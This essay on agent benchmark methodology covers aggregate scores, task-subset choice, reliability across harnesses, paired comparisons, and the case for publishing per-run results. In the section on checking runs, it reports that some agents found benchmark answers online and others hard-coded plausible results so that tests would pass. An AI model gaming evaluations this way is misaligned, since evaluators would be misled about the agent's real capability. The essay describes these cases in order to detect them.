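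The average score exceeds 1, the human level, on only ten of the games. The mean across all the games is still slightly above human level because Boxing and Krull, at 6.35 and 5.33, make up 41% of the total.

Lim and colleagues object that the interquartile mean discards whole tasks rather than chance outliers. An agent tends to get similar scores each time it plays the same game, so the lowest quarter of the scores comes mostly from the games it plays worst. In the figures above, doubling the score on each of the six lowest games would leave the interquartile mean at 0.65.

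Lim and colleagues propose splitting the games into those where earlier agents did well and those where they did badly, then taking the harmonic mean of the two groups' average scores. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so the result here is 0.34. This measure shows weak areas, but it depends on which earlier agents the evaluator uses to split the games.

Discarding the lowest scores can also hide rare but severe failures. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN, a well-known algorithm, occasionally failed catastrophically in nearly every environment tested, for instance by learning to jump off a cliff immediately. In *SUN* (2026), one method ranks second by interquartile mean but fifth by median because it collapses in some runs on the two hardest mazes. *SUN* fairly defends the interquartile mean as a measure of typical performance, but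 someone about to deploy an agent also needs to know about the collapses.

The interquartile mean works poorly for pass-or-fail results. A success rate of 60% becomes 70%, any rate of 75% or more becomes 100%, and any rate of 25% or less becomes 0%. The same problem would affect RHAE if leading models mostly either match the human baseline on a game or fail it completely.

### Which tasks the benchmark includes

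In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argue that a method can seem superior because of the tasks a research community happens to use. They re-ranked about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, using only some of the tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of control algorithms, tested random subsets of 57 datasets. With ten datasets, the full benchmark's winner lost first place in 25% of the subsets. The figure was 21% with 15 datasets, 15% with 20 and about 10% with 25. These rates probably understate how often two independent benchmarks would disagree, because each subset is part of the full benchmark, and a subset of 25 contains nearly half of it.

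Anyone who wants a particular winner can search for a subset of tasks that produces it. Among 8,000 random subsets, Omi and colleagues found, for each of three algorithms, a subset of 10 or 12 datasets that put it clearly first. A reader who sees only the final list of tasks can't tell whether someone chose it this way, so evaluators should fix the list before they see any results.

Evaluators also drop tasks to save money. Ndzomga tested ways of doing this on eight agent benchmarks, seven of them from HAL, and recommends keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that almost all agents solve or fail do little to distinguish agents by success. The rule removed 44–70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and kept the ranking close to the original, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. It didn't work on the eighth, SciCode,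 which had only four tasks in that range.

Random subsets of the same size were less reliable. On Online Mind2Web, random subsets of 86 of the 300 tasks gave an average correlation of 0.81, but individual subsets ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

These smaller task sets predicted agents' rankings much better than their scores. When the new agents used a harness that was absent from the earlier results, rankings from the best subsets still had a correlation of 0.92 with the full rankings, but the subsets predicted only 65% of the variation in full scores. Ndzomga therefore advises evaluators to publish rankings from a smaller set, not raw scores.

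This rule is riskier for composite scores because it is based only on success. It would remove a task that every agent solves, even if one agent takes ten actions and another takes 100, a difference that can still separate them on efficiency. An evaluator who wants to compute SPL or RHAE on fewer tasks should check that the subset also preserves the ranking on that score.

How many tasks an evaluator can cut depends on the benchmark. In *cua-speedrun*, the smallest subset that consistently preserved agent rankings had 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, but 52 of the 63 in its successor, OSWorld2. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), random subsets of 40 tasks, balanced across eight dimensions of teamwork, ranked about 94% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full benchmark. Selecting the 40 tasks carefully hardly improved the ranking but brought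 the scores closer to the full benchmark's.

### When more tasks don't help

Adding tasks reduces only the error that comes from tasks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of models, harnesses and tasks in about 30,000 HAL runs. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that score differences reflect only lasting differences between the things being ranked. For fixed pairs of model and harness, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all nine benchmarks. For the models themselves, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because some models did better with one harness and some with another.

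Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. An evaluator who wants to rank models would do better to spend money on more harnesses than on more tasks. These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses, and the grading errors that Liu found in HAL may account for some of the apparent differences between harnesses.

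Drawing tasks from several benchmarks also helps if the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would be enough to reach 0.71, for $8,144 instead of more than $47,000 for the full set. On every benchmark, absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings, so a set of tasks large enough to rank models may still be too small to show whether one has passed a fixed threshold.

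## Publishing results task by task

Publishing the results for every task and run lets readers change the prices, regroup the tasks or calculate a different score. They can't do this with only an agent's final score, because they can't recover the individual results from an average.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) makes the general case for breaking down results. One of its examples is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The same program would have scored higher if tested only on light-skinned faces. In another example, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital would want to know that before choosing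 between the system and its staff.

Burnell and colleagues recommend breaking results down by features that might affect performance and designing benchmarks that vary those features systematically. They also want researchers to publish every recorded result for every test item, with the item's labels. They cite a 2018 study which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

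### Applying one's own prices

The break-even price of $4.75 between agents A and B assumes that every success is worth the same. With the task-by-task table, a reader can give each task its own value and can also consider using both agents. The table below gives the net value of each choice:

| Value of a success | Agent A | Agent B | Cheapest successful agent for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 on every task | $3.00 | $4.50 | $10.00 |
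| $10 on every task | $27.00 | $16.50 | $34.00 |
| $10 on tasks 3 and 4, $1 on the others | $9.00 | −$1.50 | $16.00 |

In the last column, B runs tasks 1 and 2, A runs tasks 3 and 4, and neither runs task 5. This combination solves four tasks for $6.00, whereas running A alone costs $13.00 for the same four successes and one failure. Readers couldn't find this option from the two agents' totals.

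The $7.00 saving is a best case. It requires the agents to get the same results again and the user to identify each new task's type before assigning it.

### Finding where an agent fails

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games. It then tried the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On another game, bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Averaged over the two games, the harness raised the score from 0% to 48.6%, which could be mistaken for a moderate benefit on both.

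*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions from this. The first is that the model could read the screen and use the controls, since the right strategy was enough to win. The result on tr87 supports that. The second is that gains from a purpose-built harness on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. This example is weaker evidence for that, because neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games that the paper names, and the harness apparently carried over to tr87 but not to bp35. bp35 may simply be harder. In ARC Prize's table of human results, half of the people who tried tr87 finished it, a far larger share than for bp35.

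In *SOR-Nav*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) classified every failed run of a robot navigation system that searches simulated buildings for objects. The system succeeded in 66.1% of runs on the HM3D-v1 benchmark and 87.6% on its successor, HM3D-v2. But in 58.7% of the failures on HM3D-v1, the nearest target was on a different floor from the starting point, and HM3D-v2 has no such runs. Among runs where the nearest target was on the starting floor, the success rates were 82.1% and 87.6%, which narrows the gap from 21.5 points to 5.5.

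On a third benchmark, MP3D, success on a single floor also fell with distance, from 92.4% for targets within five metres to 36.8% for those at least 15 metres away. A developer could not have learned from the overall success rate or SPL that long searches and changes of floor needed the most work. Ji and colleagues caution that labelling a run "cross-floor" does not establish why the robot failed.

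Per-task results can also show differences in efficiency that a success rate doesn't measure. *DetourBench* (2026) reports results for each of its 25 tasks. On eight of them, all 15 runs succeeded, but the models still differed in efficiency.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents often score low on the same tasks. If an evaluator publishes only an average and a standard error for each agent, a reader has to treat the two averages as independent and will usually overestimate the uncertainty in their difference. With results for each task, the reader can make a paired comparison by subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences.

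Its advantage depends on how closely the two agents' scores rise and fall together:

squared standard error of the difference = (variance of first agent's scores + variance of second agent's scores − 2 × correlation × product of their standard deviations) ÷ number of tasks

Suppose that there are 55 tasks, that each agent's scores have a variance of 0.11, and that the correlation between them is 0.6:

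unpaired: √((0.11 + 0.11) ÷ 55) = 0.063

paired: √((0.11 + 0.11 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.11) ÷ 55) = 0.040

Pairing reduces the standard error from 6.3 points to 4.0, and the 95% margin from about 12 points to 8. A ten-point lead would therefore be convincing only with pairing. Reaching the same precision without pairing would take about 138 tasks. If the correlation were zero, pairing would not reduce the standard error.

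Per-game scores could show whether Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness would hold on new games of the same kind. Assuming the largest variances their scores allow, the margin of error on the lead is 16 points if the two models' scores are unrelated, but about 10 if their correlation is 0.6. Estimating the actual correlation requires both models' scores on each game.

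Pairing also helps with pass-or-fail results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department, considers two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. Their confidence intervals overlap, so it notes that there may be no statistical reason to prefer the second. Pairing can't change that conclusion, even if the second model solved everything the first did and four more. If two equally good models differed on four questions, all four would favor the same model 12.5% of the time.

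If the second model answered 90 correctly, the intervals would still overlap (74% to 89% and 83% to 94%). But if it solved every task the first did and seven more, the corresponding probability would be 1.6%. So when two agents attempt the same tasks, overlapping intervals are a poor reason to call them equal.

### Checking runs and changing the rules

Per-task results can help a reader find suspicious runs, such as a success in two actions where the reference solution takes ten. The reader may then find an explanation in the run's log. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks and checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents had written plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. A composite score may reward such shortcuts twice, because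 they can raise success and lower cost.

Kapoor and colleagues also found from the logs that one harness, an agent included in TAU-bench's official software, had worked examples containing actual benchmark tasks. They had already paid for the runs by then, and removed the harness from their analysis.

In about 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. That does not prove the obstacle caused the failure, but a reader may want to count those runs separately. Liu later also used HAL's logs to discover its ungraded runs and double-counted costs.

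Stored task-by-task results also remain useful when an evaluator changes a formula, because the old overall scores may not be enough to calculate the new ones. Suppose two agents each score 64% on 25 single-level games, using a squared ratio of human to agent actions. One takes 15 actions in every game against a human baseline of 12. The other matches the baseline in 16 games and fails the other nine. If the evaluator raises the baseline to 15, as ARC Prize's switch to the median player could do, the first agent's score rises to 100% and the second's stays at 64%.

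In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) rescored existing results under different rules. On MLE-Bench, where agents enter past machine-learning competitions, 34.2% of entries pass if they must beat the median competitor, but only 13.3% if they must win a gold medal. On TAU-bench, changing the grading method moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HumanEval and GPQA, where a model gives one answer to each question, alternative rules moved scores by a point or less. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter more for agents, which leave more for an evaluator to interpret.

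Masters and colleagues also used existing data to answer questions the original studies had not. The original report on one collection of multi-agent systems had compared them by success. In the released runs, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run used 11,586. The extra tokens did not necessarily cause the failures, since harder tasks may both take longer and fail more often.

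### How much evaluators publish

Recent audits suggest that most agent evaluations still disclose too little for this kind of work. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular repositories of software for training and evaluating models, and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. Of 51 scoring procedures in those repositories, 31 dropped such runs without showing how many, and 11 included them in the score without flagging them.

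*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) rates 12 well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each describes its evaluation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the audit after they could not work out why two reports on the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or programming tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring. The sample also includes early papers such as the original SWE-bench study, so current practice may be better.

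Neither audit counted how many papers publish a row for every run, so neither updates the 4% figure from 2018. Ndzomga, who needed such data to study smaller benchmarks, reports that most agent benchmarks do not publish per-task results for each agent. HAL and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were exceptions. Even public data may be scattered across nested files that take considerable work to reassemble. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard had five attempts by each of 101 agents at 89 tasks but no detailed record of cost, so a reader could use it to study consistency but not to calculate cost per success.

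Some collections are larger. The Harbor Index, which Hardy and colleagues also describe, has task-level scores from 29 agent benchmarks for nine models and four harnesses. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, all in one format that can record agents' tools and other resources.

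Only nine of the 54 models in Hardy and colleagues' HAL data appear on all nine benchmarks, which limits the paired comparisons a reader can make. *DetourBench* prints its per-task results and releases the software to repeat the evaluation, but it doesn't release the recorded runs.

### What to include

Ndzomga proposes a single flat file that anyone can load, with a row for each agent and task. Its columns are the agent, task, outcome, harness, model and submission date. That is enough for paired comparisons of success, but it contains no costs and combines repeated runs. *ETA* (2026), a paper on robot agents, adds resource use, the reason each run ended and the last stage that the agent demonstrably reached. A file for composite scores should have a row for every run and at least these columns:

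| Column | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Task and run identifiers | Matching agents on the same task and measuring variation between runs |
| Model, harness version, settings and run date | Separating a change in the agent from a change in its software |
| Success and version of the grading rules | Recalculating the success rate and tracing changes in grading |
| Actions | Calculating SPL, WES or RHAE, given the reference costs |
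| Input, output and cached tokens | Applying new prices |
| Dollars and date of the prices | Checking the original bill |
| Elapsed time | Comparing agents when speed matters |
| Reason for stopping | Telling a wrong answer from a crash, a limit or a decision to give up |
| Limits on actions, tokens, time and money | Checking whether agents had the same chance to finish |

Run dates help readers detect unannounced changes to a model. Cached tokens (stored input) need their own column because tools count them differently. Masters and colleagues found that one convention could give twice the token count of another for the same call.

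The file should include every attempted run, even if a crash left some cells empty. On SWE-bench Verified, one harness submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and another using the same version of GPT-4o submitted none for four. The gap between the harnesses is 15.6 points if the missing patches count as failures and 13.3 if they are left out. Either figure may be useful, but readers can calculate both only if the file has rows for the missing patches. A simulator fault damaged three robot runs in *ETA*, which counts them as attempts but leaves them out of its averages for resource use because their records are incomplete.

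A file of task-by-task results is small compared with the logs. HAL's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, while a table of its 21,730 runs would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. An evaluator who can't release the logs may still be able to release the table.

### Summaries that readers can make

One useful summary is the share of tasks an agent solves within each action limit. With fewer than 10 actions per task, neither A nor B solves any. With 10 to 19, B solves 40% and A solves none. With 20 or more, A solves 80% and B still solves 40%. A reader with a fixed limit can use these figures to choose an agent without deciding how much a success is worth.

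The curve assumes that the agents would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit. An agent told it has only 20 actions may explore less. The curve also can't extend past the limit used in the test or show what B would have achieved if it had continued.

In 2002, Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré proposed a related curve, the performance profile, for comparing optimization programs. For each task, it divides an agent's cost by the lowest cost of any agent that solved the task. It then plots the share of tasks that the agent solved within each multiple of that lowest cost:

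| Cost allowed, as a multiple of the cheapest success | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| Any | 80% | 40% |

At a multiple of 1, each agent gets credit for the two of the five tasks that it solved in the fewest actions. At 2, A also gets credit for the two tasks that B solved in half as many actions. The height of each curve at its right-hand end is the agent's success rate.

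A profile changes when another agent joins the comparison. If a third agent solved tasks 3 and 4 in ten actions each, A's share at a multiple of 1 would fall from 40% to zero. Dividing by a fixed number of actions avoids this. With a reference of ten actions, A solves none of the tasks at a multiple of 1 and 80% at 2, while B solves 40% at both.

Readers can also use the same data to see why A and B tie on SPL. SPL equals the area under a curve that plots the share of tasks an agent solved at or above each efficiency ratio. A's curve is 0.8 high and 0.5 wide, and B's is 0.4 high and 1 wide, so both areas are 0.40. SPL alone doesn't show that the curves have different shapes.

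Readers can also put a separate interval on each part of a composite. Suppose an agent solves 33 of 55 tasks, and its efficiency ratios on those 33 average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The 95% interval is 47% to 72% for its success rate of 60%, and 0.63 to 0.77 for its average efficiency. Most of the uncertainty in its SPL of 0.42 comes from the success rate, so more data on how often the agent succeeds would help most. Ji and colleagues plot intervals for success at each distance but none for SPL, so readers of their chart can't make this comparison.

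### Objections

Publishing detailed results may leak a private test, and the risk is serious for logs, which can contain the tasks and their solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated the danger by releasing a program that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human moves. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour codes of the earlier ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although its prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the codes. The foundation has published step-by-step human recordings only for the 25 public games.

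A table of results reveals much less than a log. Paired comparison and rescoring need only a consistent label for each task, such as "task 17", and the evaluator can add a broad category without describing the task. ISED recommends transparency by default, but advises evaluators to keep a large share of test items private and to reserve sensitive details for developers or trusted bodies. Even anonymous rows carry some risk, because a developer could test many versions of an agent and keep the changes that improve results on particular tasks. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can limit the number of submissions or delay the detailed results.

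Results for single tasks are also noisy. If two agents are equally good on all 55 tasks, testing each task at a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about three significant differences on average. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 94%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 55 keeps that chance to at most 5% but requires more data. With three runs per agent, a two-sided exact test would not reach significance even at the 5% level if one agent always succeeded and the other always failed. Passing the stricter threshold with the same split takes at least seven runs per agent.

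Per-task results are better for finding patterns than for declaring a winner on each task. Burnell and colleagues recommend using a large and varied set of test items, correcting for multiple comparisons and, where possible, choosing the important features before the analysis. A developer who notices that an agent fails on three similar games can test whether the pattern holds on new ones.

Authors may also highlight the tasks that flatter their own agent. A complete table doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers see what the highlights leave out. It can't reveal unreported runs. Masters and colleagues accept that their proposed format can't prevent selective reporting, though it requires a record of what each score omits. Fixing the task list and the number of runs in advance would make missing results easier to notice.

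Publishing also takes work, and researchers may fear that others will find flaws in their systems or beat them to a discovery. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving each set of results an identifier that later papers can cite, so that the people who produced the data get credit. Funders could also require grant recipients to release their results.

Most people who look at a leaderboard want one number and will never open the task-by-task results. Burnell and colleagues accept that aggregates allow quick comparisons, and ask for detailed results "instead of, or alongside," them. HAL already publishes its logs as well as a leaderboard, so readers who want more detail can find it.
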